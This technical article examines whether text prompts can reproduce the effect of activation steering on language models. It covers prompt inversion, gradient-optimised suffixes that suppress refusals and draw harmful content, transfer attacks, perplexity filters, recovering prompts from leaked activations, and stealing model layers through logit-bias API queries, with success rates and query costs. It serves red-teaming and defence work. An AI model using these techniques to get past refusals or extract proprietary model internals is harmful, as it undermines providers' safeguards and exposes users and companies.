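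Suppose a model has a vocabulary of three tokens, a, b and c, and activations with only two entries:

| Text so far | Activation if the next token is a | If it is b | If it is c |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| a | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |

A tester observes the activations (1, 0) and (1, 1). Only the token "a" produces the first activation, and only "b" produces the second when it follows "a", so the prompt was "ab". With a vocabulary of three tokens, finding this prompt takes at most six trials, although there are nine possible prompts of two tokens. For a prompt of $T$ tokens and a vocabulary of size $|V|$, SIPIT needs at most $T|V|$ trials, while a search through all prompts of that length would need $|V|^T$.

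Now the tester steers by adding $\lambda v = (0.3, 0.4)$, a vector of length 0.5, at both positions. The activations become (1.3, 0.4) and (1.3, 1.4), and no token produces the first one. The nearest token is a, at a distance of 0.5, while b is about 1.4 away and c about 2.3. If the tester accepts a and continues, the nearest second token is b, also 0.5 away. The search therefore returns the original prompt, which has none of the steering effect.

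SIPIT reliably recovers prompts from natural activations. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts of 20 tokens each in GPT-2 Small, and it recovered every token. It took 28 seconds per prompt on average when it used gradients to choose which tokens to try first, and about 65 minutes when it tried them in random order. On 4-bit versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, it recovered all 50 test prompts after trying about 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. They also proved that SIPIT still finds the right token if the error in the activation at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens there.

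### Running the search on steered states

Mishra and colleagues ran SIPIT on three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct and Gemma-3-1B. They steered the models with a refusal vector on 10 harmful requests, and on 10 ordinary questions with an "evil" persona vector, which makes a model answer like a malicious character. SIPIT recovered the original prompts from the unsteered activations in every model, but on the steered activations it failed at the first token for every prompt in every model.

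That first failure is unsurprising, because text barely affects the activation at the first position. An attacker is more interested in the positions just before the reply.

The researchers then took the nearest token at each position. This usually recovered the original prompt exactly, and otherwise the result differed at a few positions, such as a special marker at the end. The model answered these reconstructed prompts as if nobody had steered it. Stronger steering didn't bring other tokens closer.

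A short calculation suggests why. Let $x$ be the natural activation of the original prompt at some position, and let $d$ be the change in it when a candidate text replaces that prompt. The squared distance from the candidate to the steered activation is

$$\lVert (x+d) - (x+\lambda v)\rVert^2 = \lVert \lambda v\rVert^2 - 2\lambda\, v\cdot d + \lVert d\rVert^2$$

For the original prompt, $d=0$ and the distance is the length of $\lambda v$. Another text comes closer only if $2\lambda\, v\cdot d > \lVert d\rVert^2$, so $d$ has to point fairly strongly in the steering direction. In a space with thousands of dimensions, two unrelated directions are nearly perpendicular, so swapping one token for another tends to make $\lVert d\rVert^2$ large while adding little to $2\lambda\, v\cdot d$. This test would therefore probably return the original prompt for almost any steering vector, whether or not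 some carefully chosen text could come closer.

SIPIT is also a weak way to search for a prompt that comes close to a given state. It fixes each token before searching for the next, which does no harm when an exact match exists. When none exists, a token that seems worse at first might lead to a better match later, but SIPIT never tries continuing from it. For a 10-token prompt and Llama's vocabulary, it examines at most 1.3 million of about $10^{51}$ candidates, all of the original length.

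In a second experiment, Mishra and colleagues dropped the restriction on length. They put up to 64 examples before a harmful request, each pairing another harmful request with the steered model's answer to it. Long lists of such examples can get a model to comply. The researchers then compared the activations on the request and on a fixed steered reply with those from the steered run.

With 32 to 64 examples, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct refused less often, but its activations moved further from the steered ones. They were closest with no examples. In the Qwen and Gemma models and a 4-bit version of Llama, more examples also increased the distance, but only slightly. Mishra and colleagues conclude that examples and steering suppress refusals by different internal means.

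That conclusion is plausible, but the distances alone don't establish it. Sixty-four examples change the activations in many ways unrelated to refusing, and all of these changes enter $\lVert d\rVert^2$. The total distance can therefore grow even while the examples push the activations in the steering direction. Measuring $v\cdot d$ separately would show whether they do. The drop in refusals may also overstate how often the model complied, because the researchers counted any reply without stock refusal phrases as a success. In one of their samples, the model with 64 examples answered a request for a hacking program with a plan to promote a secure network.

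They tried a few other searches more briefly. An automatic prompt optimiser wrote instructions that contained the opening of the steered answer, but the model still refused. When they told Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to copy out the steered answer, it did so word for word, but its activations on those words didn't match the steered ones. Copying gives an attacker no new information, but it shows that the same output can come from different states. Soft prompts of up to 15 vectors failed to reproduce the steered answers, even though the non-surjectivity theorems don't cover soft prompts.

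### Optimising a suffix to match steered activations

None of these searches adjusts a whole prompt step by step to bring its activations closer to the steered ones. Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis at ETH Zürich, does. The target covers only the template tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. Akar runs the plain request through the model, adds a steering vector at those tokens in four middle and later layers, and records the resulting activations. The search then looks for a 20-token suffix, placed after the request, whose own activations at the same template tokens come close to the recorded ones. With $s$ for the request, $w$ for the suffix and $\hat{x}$ for the steered target, it minimises

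$$J(w) = \sum_{l}\sum_{p} \big\lVert x_p^{(l)}(s \oplus w) - \hat{x}_p^{(l)}(s)\big\rVert^2$$

where $l$ runs over the four layers and $p$ over the template tokens.

The search procedure is greedy coordinate gradient, a common text attack that uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens, tests a batch of single replacements and keeps the best. Attackers normally use it to make a compliant opening more likely, and Akar changes only the quantity being minimised. The search tests 512 candidates at each of 250 steps, or 128,000 suffixes per request. The finished suffix is ordinary input, so the attacker doesn't have to edit activations when the model answers.

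Akar tested four open models with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters on two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing. For Gemma-2-2B, the thesis compares the suffix both with the steering it imitates and with a conventional suffix that aims at a fixed opening:

| Method on Gemma-2-2B | Answers in German (30 prompts) | Harmful content (22 requests) | No refusal phrase (22 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
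| Steering at the template tokens | 90.0% | 50.0% | 81.8% |
| Suffix that matches the steered activations | 86.7% | 27.3% | 90.9% |
| Suffix that aims at a fixed opening | 36.7% | 13.6% | 36.4% |

For German, the suffix recovers nearly all of the steering effect. The other three models answered in German in 97 to 100% of cases. Anyone can get a German answer by asking for one, so this result mainly shows that the search works.

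The refusal result is closer to the running case. A classifier from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, judged whether the replies actually contained harmful content. In Gemma, steering produced such content for 11 of the 22 requests and the suffix for 6. Without either, the four models produced it for one to three requests, so the suffix recovered between 37 and 50% of the increase that steering caused in Gemma. These numbers are small, and three or four different replies would change the result. In Qwen3-1.7B, the suffix produced harmful content for 40.9% of requests and the conventional suffix for 50.0%, so imitating a steered state isn't always an attacker's best option.

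Akar charts the suffixes' distance from the target state as a share of its starting value, but doesn't state a final figure. The distance falls quickly, then hardly changes after about 100 steps. Soft suffixes of 20 vectors came closer than any suffix made of real tokens, so part of the gap comes from the restriction to real tokens or from the difficulty of searching among them. Replacing each vector in a soft suffix with the nearest real token didn't help, since the resulting text produced no German answers.

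Akar also reversed the procedure. For each German prompt, the thesis measures how the suffix changes the activations at the template tokens, then removes the suffix and adds that change as a steering vector. This produced German answers in 50.0% of cases at the original strength and 63.3% at double strength. Averaging the change over all 30 suffixes worked better, at 66.7% and 80.0%. The changes at these few positions account for much of the suffix's effect, but they may not account for all of it, because the model can also attend to the suffix directly while it writes its reply.

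These results are compatible with the non-surjectivity theorems and with the failed inversions of Mishra and colleagues, because Akar never finds an exact match and doesn't need one. The targets also differ, since Mishra and colleagues tried to match every position from the first token onwards, while Akar matches a handful of positions after the attacker's text. When Akar placed the optimised text before the request instead and extended the target to the request's own positions, the rate of German answers fell from 60.0% to 33.3% at the default strength. Matching more positions seems to make the search considerably harder, as one would expect from the counting argument.

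An attacker with only text access can reach the states Akar found, but finding them takes gradients. The attacker could prepare a suffix on an open model and try it on another, but Akar's suffixes against refusals mostly transferred badly. One suffix, trained on 22 requests at once, drew harmful content from Gemma-2-2B for 45.5% of them but from the larger Gemma-2-9B for none. A suffix from Qwen3-1.7B transferred better, drawing harmful content from Qwen2.5-1.5B for 31.8% of requests.

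The suffixes are also mostly unreadable, which could make them easy for a provider to filter out. *ContextBench* (2025) looks for fluent text that strongly activates a chosen internal feature, and notes that greedy coordinate gradient doesn't enforce fluency. Its search methods use a language model to keep the text natural. Strongly activating one feature is easier than matching a whole activation vector, and it may be enough for an attacker if that feature controls the behaviour. Akar had a larger model rewrite the suffix into readable text halfway through the search. This raised the share of German answers to new prompts from 73.3% to 96.7% on Gemma-2-2B, but generally made the results for refusals worse.

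### When an added token and a steering vector have the same effect

Akar's evidence is experimental. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, derive a mathematical connection between prompting and steering, though for a much smaller part of the model: a single attention head in one layer. A head compares the activation $x$ at the current position with the activation $x_j$ at each position it can see, and outputs a weighted average:

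$$o(x) = \frac{\sum_j a_j\, W_V x_j}{\sum_j a_j}, \qquad a_j = \exp\!\left(\frac{(W_Q x)^\top W_K x_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

The matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are part of the model's weights, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in $W_K x_j$. The number $a_j$ sets how much attention position $j$ gets, and $W_V x_j$ is the information that position passes on.

Adding a prompt token $p$ after the last input token $t$ adds one term to each sum. Steering changes the term for $t$ instead. The two give the same output if the steered token gets the combined weight $a_t + a_p$ and passes on the weighted average of what $t$ and $p$ would have passed on. Zhu and Zhu prove that a steering vector $r$ with this effect exists whenever there is some vector $z$ with

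$$W_V z = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (W_Q x)^\top W_K z \neq 0$$

Adding a multiple of $z$ to the token changes how much attention it gets without changing the information it passes on. This makes it possible to adjust the two separately, with

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t+a_p}(x_p - x_t) + c\,z$$

where the number $c$ sets the weight to the right value. In practice the condition is easy to satisfy, because $W_V$ typically compresses thousands of entries to a hundred or so, and many directions vanish in the process.

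This $r$ fits one particular $x$. When the head processes a different activation $x'$, the two outputs can drift apart, but only by a limited amount:

$$\lVert o_{\text{steer}}(x') - o_{\text{prompt}}(x')\rVert \le \min\left\{D,\; \frac{D\,\big(2\lVert W_K(x_p-x_t)\rVert + \lVert W_K r\rVert\big)}{4\sqrt{d_k}}\;\rho\right\}$$

Here $D$ is the largest distance between any two of the vectors $W_V x_j$ in the prompted context. The match stays exact as long as $W_Q x' - W_Q x$ is perpendicular to both $W_K(x_p-x_t)$ and $W_K r$. The distance from $W_Q x'$ to the set of vectors that satisfy this condition is $\rho$. The error bound grows in proportion to $\rho$ until it reaches $D$.

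The derivation holds all other activations fixed and leaves out normalisation and position encoding. Zhu and Zhu checked it in OLMo 3 7B, an open model that has both. The error was very small at $\rho=0$ and grew with the distance. It also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. The result doesn't extend to the full model, because several heads in one layer may need incompatible steering vectors, and changes in one layer alter the activations that later layers receive.

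Another limitation for the running case is that the theorem constructs a steering vector from a prompt token, whereas the tester starts with a steering vector and wants a prompt. The construction isn't reversible in general, because real tokens give only finitely many choices of $x_p$. The construction also always increases the attention that the steered token gets, so it can't produce a steering vector that reduces this attention.

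Zhu and Zhu use the theorem to motivate a technique they call Prefix Steering. The prefix is a short run of positions, starting at the last prompt token, where someone edits the activations rather than the text. The model then continues without further edits. This technique requires write access. In tests on four models and five tasks, steering at one to five positions often kept much of the effect of steering the whole reply and did less damage to the model's general abilities.

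This matters to text attackers because they might have fewer positions to match. The counting argument rules out covering every sequence of states in a long steered reply, but it is much weaker for a single edited position. However, the safety task in these tests steered models towards refusing. Akar steered Gemma-2-2B at the template tokens alone and drew harmful content for half of the requests, which is more direct evidence that a few positions are enough to suppress refusals.

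### Outputs that short prompts can reach

Interest in what prompts can reach began with outputs, not internal states. Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, borrowed the idea of a reachable set from control theory, the branch of engineering concerned with steering machines by their inputs. The only earlier work on the subject they knew of had considered only meaningful sentences, while they allowed any sequence of tokens. For a given text $s$, their reachable set $\mathcal{R}^k(s)$ contains every output that the model can produce after somebody puts a prompt of at most $k$ tokens in front of $s$. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a dataset of texts and desired outputs $y$ if

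$$\Pr\big[\,y \notin \mathcal{R}^k(s)\,\big] \le \epsilon$$

"What's the Magic Word? A Control Theory of LLM Prompting" tested Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b on passages from Wikipedia, with a single next token as the desired output. Prompts of up to 10 tokens could make the actual next token the model's top choice in over 97% of cases. For the 75 tokens that the model itself considered most likely, the rate was at least 85%. For targets sampled evenly from the whole ranking, from most to least likely, it was only 46% in Falcon-7b. Yet prompts of four tokens or fewer made a few of the least likely tokens the most likely, so a low initial probability doesn't necessarily make an output unreachable.

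The other 54% of those targets may be unreachable, or the search may have missed the prompts that reach them. With the 65,536-token vocabulary that Bhargava and colleagues give for Falcon, there are $2^{160}$ possible prompts of 10 tokens but only $2^{16}$ possible next tokens. They say their experiments give only a lower bound on the reachable set.

They also prove a limit on what a prompt can make one self-attention layer produce. No prompt of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output if, at any position, the layer's output without the added prompt has a component perpendicular to the desired output that is longer than $k\gamma$. Here $\gamma$ depends on the weights, the given text and the maximum length of the prompt's vectors. Such a guarantee would be useful to a defender because it covers all prompts at once. But $\gamma$ contains an exponential of the size of the weights, so the bound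 is probably too loose to exclude much in practice, and it doesn't apply to a full model.

A later paper, *GenCtrl* (2026), estimates reachable sets statistically, with a guarantee that the estimate is probably close to the truth. It finds that current models are seldom controllable, even on simple tasks. Full controllability is a stricter requirement than the one behind the 97% in Bhargava and colleagues' results, because every desired output has to be reachable from every starting point. An attacker needs only one harmful output from one starting point. Estimates from samples also describe typical inputs better than rare ones, and attack prompts can be extremely rare.

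### Practical rules for testers

A tester checking whether text can approximate a steered state should exclude every position before the attacker's text, since that text can't change the activations there. For a suffix, the most useful positions are the template tokens just before the reply. If the attacker can also put text in front of the request, the request's positions become relevant too. When the steering continues during the reply, the steered and prompted runs should contain the same reply, as in the many-example experiment, because different words produce different activations even without steering.

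It makes sense to compare the prompt's state with the target state at the steered layer and at least one later layer, because later layers may amplify some differences and be unaffected by others. Distances also tend to grow with depth, so the deepest layers can dominate a plain sum over layers. Dividing each layer's distance by a baseline for that layer avoids this.

The obvious baseline is the distance between the steered and unsteered runs of the same request, which at the steered layer is the length of $\lambda v$. A candidate prompt at least this far from the steered state is no closer to it than the original request. The tester should also measure how much the activations differ when the same prompt runs alone and in a batch, because smaller distances have no meaning. Ordinary rewordings of the request give a third comparison, showing how much the activations vary when the behaviour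 stays the same.

Raw distances don't carry over from one model to another. When Nikolaou and colleagues looked for collisions, the closest pair of prompts in the final layer was more than 14 times as far apart in Phi-4-mini-instruct as in Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the total distance, it is worth reporting how far the candidate moves the activations in the steering direction, as a share of the full steering vector:

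$$\frac{(x_{\text{candidate}} - x_{\text{original}})\cdot \lambda v}{\lVert \lambda v\rVert^2}$$

A value near 1 with a large total distance means that the prompt reproduces the steering but also changes much else. If the value is near 0, the prompt works through a different mechanism, if it works at all.

If the search fails, the tester learns only that this search found nothing better within its budget. The smallest distance found is an upper limit on the true minimum, and the highest success rate found is a lower limit on the rate that text prompts can reach. More searching can improve both results. When Akar doubled the number of steps, the share of harmful replies rose from 27.3% to 31.8% in Gemma-2-2B and from 40.9% to 54.5% in Qwen3-1.7B.

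Testers can check a search method by running it on a natural state whose prompt they already know. Nikolaou and colleagues did this with HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method, which recovered none of the 20-token prompts despite running for about 100 minutes on each. If a search can't find a prompt that is known to exist, its failure on a steered state is very weak evidence that no close prompt exists. Searching over soft prompts also helps, because they include every real prompt of the same length. If even a thorough soft search finds nothing close, a real prompt is less likely to come close, though soft searches can also get stuck.

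Finally, the tester has to run the candidate prompt and judge the model's reply, because a state close to the target doesn't guarantee the behaviour. Akar reports that some suffixes matched the target closely and still failed to produce harmful content. In Qwen3-1.7B, soft suffixes led to German answers in only 70.0% of cases at the higher steering strength, against 96.7% for suffixes of real tokens, even though the soft ones matched the target more closely. Many of the replies to soft suffixes were empty, probably because the target was too extreme.

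How replies are judged matters at least as much as the distance. Akar also tested an earlier method that matches only the direction of the activations. None of the 22 replies it drew from Gemma-2-2B contained a stock refusal phrase, but the HarmBench classifier found harmful content in only one of them (4.5%).

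## What an attacker gains by reading logits or activations

Read access leaves an attacker's reachable set unchanged and enlarges their findable set, because they learn more from each attempt.

Suppose an attacker tries a thousand suffixes and the model refuses every time. The attacker can't tell from the replies which suffix came closest to working, but can tell from the logits, which show how likely each suffix made a compliant opening word. An attacker who can read activations could also compute the refusal vector, by the same averaging and subtraction as the tester in the running case, and measure how far each suffix pushes the activations away from refusing. They could calculate the tester's steered state at the chosen layer too, but they can't put it into the model, so they still have to look for a prompt that produces a state close to it.

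### Recovering the final hidden state from logits

Let $g$ be the final hidden state, meaning the residual stream after the last layer and the last rescaling step, and let $d$ be its number of entries, the model's width. The unembedding step multiplies $g$ by a fixed matrix $W$ with one row for every token in the vocabulary, which gives the logits $z$:

$$z = W g$$

The vocabulary is much larger than $d$, so there are far more logits than unknowns. Anyone who knows $W$ can solve for $g$ if the columns of $W$ are linearly independent. A customer of a closed model doesn't know $W$, but can still recover $g$ up to an unknown linear map.

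Take a model of width 2 with a vocabulary of four tokens and

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 2 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

| Prompt | Final hidden state (secret) | Logits (visible) | Attacker's description of the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | (1, 2, 3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 2 | (3, 1) | (3, 1, 4, 5) | (0, 1) |
| 3 | (5, 5) | (5, 5, 10, 5) | (2, 1) |

The third list of logits is twice the first plus the second. Every further prompt also gives a combination of the first two lists, so the attacker concludes that the width is 2 and describes the third state as (2, 1). A single linear map turns all the descriptions in the last column into the true states, but the attacker can't determine that map from the logits.

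Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, applied this reasoning to real models. If $Q$ is the matrix whose columns are the logits for $n$ prompts and $H$ the matrix of their hidden states, then $Q = WH$, and so

$$\mathrm{rank}(Q) \le d$$

The rank of $Q$ equals $d$ once the prompts' hidden states span all $d$ dimensions, provided that $W$ has full rank. Rounding errors obscure the exact rank, so the researchers computed the singular values of $Q$, which measure how much it varies in each direction, and looked for a sudden drop in their size. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model of width 2,048, slightly more than 2,048 prompts were enough to find the drop. The method gave 757 for GPT-2 Small, whose nominal width is 768, because that model's hidden states effectively occupy only 757 dimensions.

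APIs usually return log probabilities instead of logits. The two differ by a constant, and subtracting the average log probability over the whole vocabulary removes it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) shows that the results still lie in a space of at most $d$ dimensions, so the same argument applies.

An unknown linear map distorts distances. In the example, the true distance between states 2 and 3 is twice that between states 1 and 2, but in the attacker's description it is only 1.4 times as large. The model's last rescaling step helps the attacker correct this. It gives all hidden states the same length, so they lie on a sphere, which $W$ turns into an ellipsoid. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (Khilar, 2026) fits that ellipsoid in a toy model of width 64 and recovers $W$ almost perfectly up to a rotation, which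 preserves distances. No analysis of logits can remove the rotation, since rotating every hidden state and adjusting $W$ to compensate leaves all logits the same. At width $d$, the fit has to determine $d(d+1)/2$ numbers, which is 2,080 at width 64 and about 8.4 million at width 4,096. Carlini and colleagues had no efficient algorithm for this step.

An attacker learns much less from logits about the layers below, where testers usually steer. Khilar adds a lower layer to the toy model and feeds it inputs that vary in only 8 of the 64 directions. Of the 2,048 numbers in the layer's first weight matrix, 1,792 can then change freely without affecting any output.

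Two versions of the toy model that differ only in those free numbers give identical answers to every input, but a steering vector in one of the 56 unused directions could affect them differently. An outsider who knew every output of such a model therefore still couldn't predict how it behaves under steering. Real activations probably use many more directions than the toy model's, so this limitation may be smaller in practice.

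### Extracting model information from commercial APIs

Commercial APIs in early 2024 returned log probabilities for only a few top tokens. Carlini and colleagues got around this by adding a bias $B$ to the logits of chosen tokens. They pushed four tokens at a time into the visible top five and compared each with a reference token $R$ that was already there. If $y_i$ and $y_R$ are the log probabilities returned, the difference between the original logits is

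$$z_i - z_R = y_i - y_R - B$$

Repeating this for every token in the vocabulary gives all the logits for one prompt, up to a constant. Setting the bias is a form of write access, but the attacker uses it here only to read the logits.

With OpenAI's permission, the researchers extracted all of $W$, up to a linear map, from the company's ada model for $4 and from babbage for $12. They also measured the widths of three other OpenAI models, including two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo for $200 and $800. OpenAI confirmed that all the widths were right but asked the researchers not to publish those of gpt-3.5-turbo.

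Finlayson and colleagues independently estimated gpt-3.5-turbo's width. Their singular values dropped between the 4,600th and 4,650th, but they guessed that the width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs would inflate the estimate. The first reason is weak, since Carlini and colleagues found that OpenAI's babbage-002 has a width of 1,536, which is not a power of two.

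Carlini and colleagues also compared how many queries it takes to recover the logits through more restricted interfaces. The last column is calculated from their averages for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

| What the API returns | Restriction on the bias | Queries per logit | Queries for all logits of one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of the top five tokens | Any value in a wide range | 0.25 | 25,000 |
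| Log probability of the top token | Only 0 or −1 | 1.0 | 100,000 |
| Text only | Any value in a wide range | 3.7 | 370,000 |

Hiding log probabilities thus means that recovering the logits takes about 15 times as many queries, but it doesn't keep them secret while customers can still set a bias. The text-only method adjusts the biases until a different token becomes the most likely, and infers the logits from the size of the adjustment. An attacker who has already collected full outputs for $d$ suitable prompts needs fewer queries for each new prompt, because about $d$ of its logits determine all the rest, just as two logits determine the other two in the example. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that this reduces the queries per prompt from 25,000 to about 800 for a model like gpt-3.5-turbo.

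After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. Adding noise to the logits is another possible defence, but it protects the weights better than the width. In Khilar's toy model, the width of 64 was still visible when the noise was as large as the logits, while the error in the recovered matrix grew in proportion to the noise.

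Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer. An attacker trying to get past refusals would probably find it less useful than the log probabilities, which can guide a search for a prompt that works.

### Which providers still return log probabilities

Developers can request log probabilities from OpenAI's GPT-6 models only when they set the reasoning effort to "none", according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't offer that setting, so they don't return log probabilities. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna offer it and may return log probabilities when reasoning is off.

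Support for log probabilities was inconsistent in the previous generation of models. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one user reported getting up to five alternatives per token from GPT-5.1, but GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 returned a server error when the user asked for more than one. Another user later reported getting 20 from GPT-5.4, but not from its smaller version.

In July 2025, Google introduced log probabilities for its Gemini models on Vertex AI, its cloud platform for AI developers. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to see why a model chose one word over another. An older edition of Google Cloud's *Content generation parameters* gives a maximum of 20 candidates per token. The newer Japanese edition, *コンテンツ生成パラメータ*, has no section on log probabilities.

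Google appears to have withdrawn logprobs on purpose. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt asked whether their absence was a bug and was told that the 3.x models intentionally no longer return them. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but a user in another thread, *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, reports that they stopped working on 2.5 as well. Forum posts are weak evidence, but these are consistent with the change in Google's documentation.

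According to Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, the company's endpoint for software written for OpenAI's interface ignores requests for log probabilities or a logit bias.

So an attacker who targets one of these companies' strongest models will usually see only text. Some companies that host open models return log probabilities, but this adds little, because the attacker could download the same weights and read any internal state. Log probabilities now matter as a separate level of access mainly for smaller or older closed models.

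### Searching with replies, log probabilities or gradients

If a new suffix raises the chance of a compliant opening from one in a million to one in 100,000, an attacker who sees only text would need about 100,000 replies to observe a single success, and many more to be confident that the suffix had helped. An attacker who can read log probabilities would see the tenfold improvement in one query. If the API reports only the top 20 tokens, the compliant word must be among them, or the attacker must raise it into the top 20 by adding a bias to its logit.

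Text replies can be more informative than this example suggests. A person or another language model can read the reason for a refusal and reword the request to avoid it. They are searching for a persuasive request, whereas a search guided by numbers can also find strings that make no sense to a reader.

Gradients provide information about many candidate tokens at once. With Llama 3's vocabulary, a 20-token suffix has about 2.6 million possible single-token replacements. To compare them all by log probability, an attacker has to run the model once for each. One gradient calculation estimates the effect of every replacement and takes about as much compute as a few ordinary runs. The estimates are rough because they describe tiny changes to an embedding, and replacing a token is a large change, so greedy coordinate gradient still tests a shortlist. With 512 candidates per step, as in Akar's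 search, it tests about 0.02% of the possible replacements. In tests on known prompts, gradients made SIPIT roughly 140 times as fast at recovering them.

Even with gradients, the search that Jain and colleagues examined in 2023 took 500 steps on the open models Vicuna-7B and Guanaco-7B, within a budget of 513,000 evaluations. Its suffixes succeeded in 79% of attacks on Vicuna and 96% on Guanaco.

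These evaluations are easy to hide because they all run on the attacker's own machine. An attacker who searched a closed model through its API would have to send every candidate to the provider, who could charge for the queries, limit their rate or notice the pattern. The number of queries to the target therefore matters more to such an attacker than the total number of evaluations.

### Transferring an attack from an open model

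In a transfer attack, an attacker with no read access to the target gets gradients from an open model, called a surrogate. They search for a prompt on the surrogate, then send it to the closed target as ordinary text. The surrogate only helps the attacker choose where to look in the target's reachable set.

Jain and colleagues' results show how uneven transfer can be. They also tested suffixes found by searching on Vicuna and Guanaco against three models not used in the search. The attacks succeeded 70% of the time on Falcon-7B-Instruct, 12% on MPT-7B-Chat and 4% on ChatGLM-6B. The Falcon figure may overstate the suffixes' effect, since a model that rarely refuses would score high even without them. Jain and colleagues note that earlier suffixes of this kind had transferred easily to commercial models such as ChatGPT, but those tests used 2023 models.

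Akar's more recent suffixes transferred just as unevenly, and one failed completely on a larger model from the same family. All these models are small, so the results are weak evidence of how well attacks transfer to today's strongest closed models.

A low transfer rate may still be enough for a patient attacker. If each suffix had an independent 4% chance of success, at least one of 50 would work with a probability of

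$$1 - 0.96^{50} \approx 87\%$$

The true figure would be lower because the attempts aren't independent. If one suffix fails against a model, others from the same search probably will too.

Providers can also filter incoming text. Jain and colleagues tested filters that reject prompts with high perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is according to a language model. The filters caught at least 99% of the suffixes. When the researchers also made the search favour fluent text, the attacks became less effective. Ten-token suffixes worked best, with an average success rate of 52%, and 32% of them passed a filter that checked the prompt ten tokens at a time. But this filter also rejected about 9% of ordinary requests, too many for a provider to discard outright. A better search method could also weaken the defence.

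An attacker can build a surrogate for the target by distillation, collecting many of its replies and training their own model to imitate them. The attacker can then compute the copy's gradients, and a copy that has learned the target's refusals may be better for developing attacks than an unrelated open model.

However, the copy has its own activation space. Its layers may differ from the target's in number and width, and its internal states need not match the target's even if all its outputs do. Khilar shows this by adding two units with cancelling effects to the toy model's lower layer, widening the layer from 32 to 34 units without changing any output. A steering vector that suppresses refusals in the copy therefore isn't a vector in the target's activation space, and the target may not even have a layer of the right width to add it to. If steering makes the copy fail, that doesn't establish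 that the target has the same weakness, let alone that an attacker can trigger it. The attacker can use the copy to search for a prompt, but then has to try that prompt on the target, as in any other transfer attack.

### Prompts exposed by leaked activations

Read access can also harm the model's other users. Some systems run a model's early layers on the user's device and send only the activations to a server, but this may not keep the text private. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026) reconstructed prompts from the last-layer activations of GPT-2 Small, using the model's weights. Its method recovered 66.9% of ten-token web texts exactly, and 97.5% when the search ran longer and tested more candidate tokens at each position. Another method, SIPIT, recovered every prompt in the paper's comparison and was at least 27 times as fast.

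Someone who intercepts such activations can therefore read what a user wrote. This breaches confidentiality but doesn't let the eavesdropper produce any new state in the model. It could help an attacker indirectly if the recovered text included the provider's hidden instructions, because the attacker could then prepend them to a surrogate model's input and search for an attack under more realistic conditions. Finlayson and colleagues mention earlier research that reconstructed hidden prompts from a model's output probabilities alone.

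## What an attacker gains by writing embeddings or activations

An attacker who can only read a model's internals still has to send text, so they can produce only finitely many internal states. Write access removes this limit. Depending on their access, an attacker can set the vectors that enter the first layer (a soft prompt), the vectors that later positions read at every layer, or any activation in the model. Sending real tokens is the weakest case, because a real prompt is a soft prompt whose vectors come from the model's embedding table.

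### Image and audio inputs

Many chat models also accept images or sound. A separate network, the encoder, converts a picture into vectors, which the model processes alongside the text embeddings. Someone who uploads a picture chooses its pixels, but the encoder computes the vectors. *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations* (Fort, 2023) therefore overstates what a user can do when it describes such input as a way for attackers to modify activations directly.

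A user who uploads pictures therefore has finer control than one who types text, but less than one who writes soft prompts. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If each can take 256 values, the number of possible pictures is

$$2^{8 \times 150{,}528} = 2^{1{,}204{,}224}$$

A picture offers as many choices as about 71,000 tokens of Llama 3 text, at about 17 bits per token. One second of audio, at 16,000 samples of 16 bits each, offers as many as about 15,000 tokens. But a single vector of 4,096 16-bit numbers can take $2^{65{,}536}$ values, so there are only enough pictures to cover all combinations of 18 such vectors. Encoders often produce hundreds of vectors per picture, so most combinations of those vectors don't correspond to any picture.

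So the reachable set is still finite, and a randomly drawn steering vector would almost surely produce a state that no picture can. Pictures probably help an attacker more by enlarging the findable set than by enlarging the reachable set. Unlike a token, a pixel can change by one step out of 255, so an attacker with gradients can improve a picture gradually and round the pixel values at the end.

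*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) lists many published attacks that use image inputs. Attackers with full access to a model have optimised pictures that make it produce harmful text. Because many models use the same public encoders, others can compute gradients through the encoder without having the rest of the model. Attackers with access to neither the model nor its encoder have written a forbidden request into a picture, which the model may accept even if it would reject the same request as text. This method needs no fine control over pixels and exploits a gap in the model's safety training. The attacks show that image inputs give attackers extra routes, but not that an attacker with pictures succeeds more often than a skilled attacker with text alone.

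### Soft prompts can reach every state at a layer

Soft prompts let the attacker bypass the encoder or embedding table. Jiang and Haghtalab proved that this completely changes the reachable set. Their theorem concerns surjectivity, the property that every possible output of a function has at least one input that produces it.

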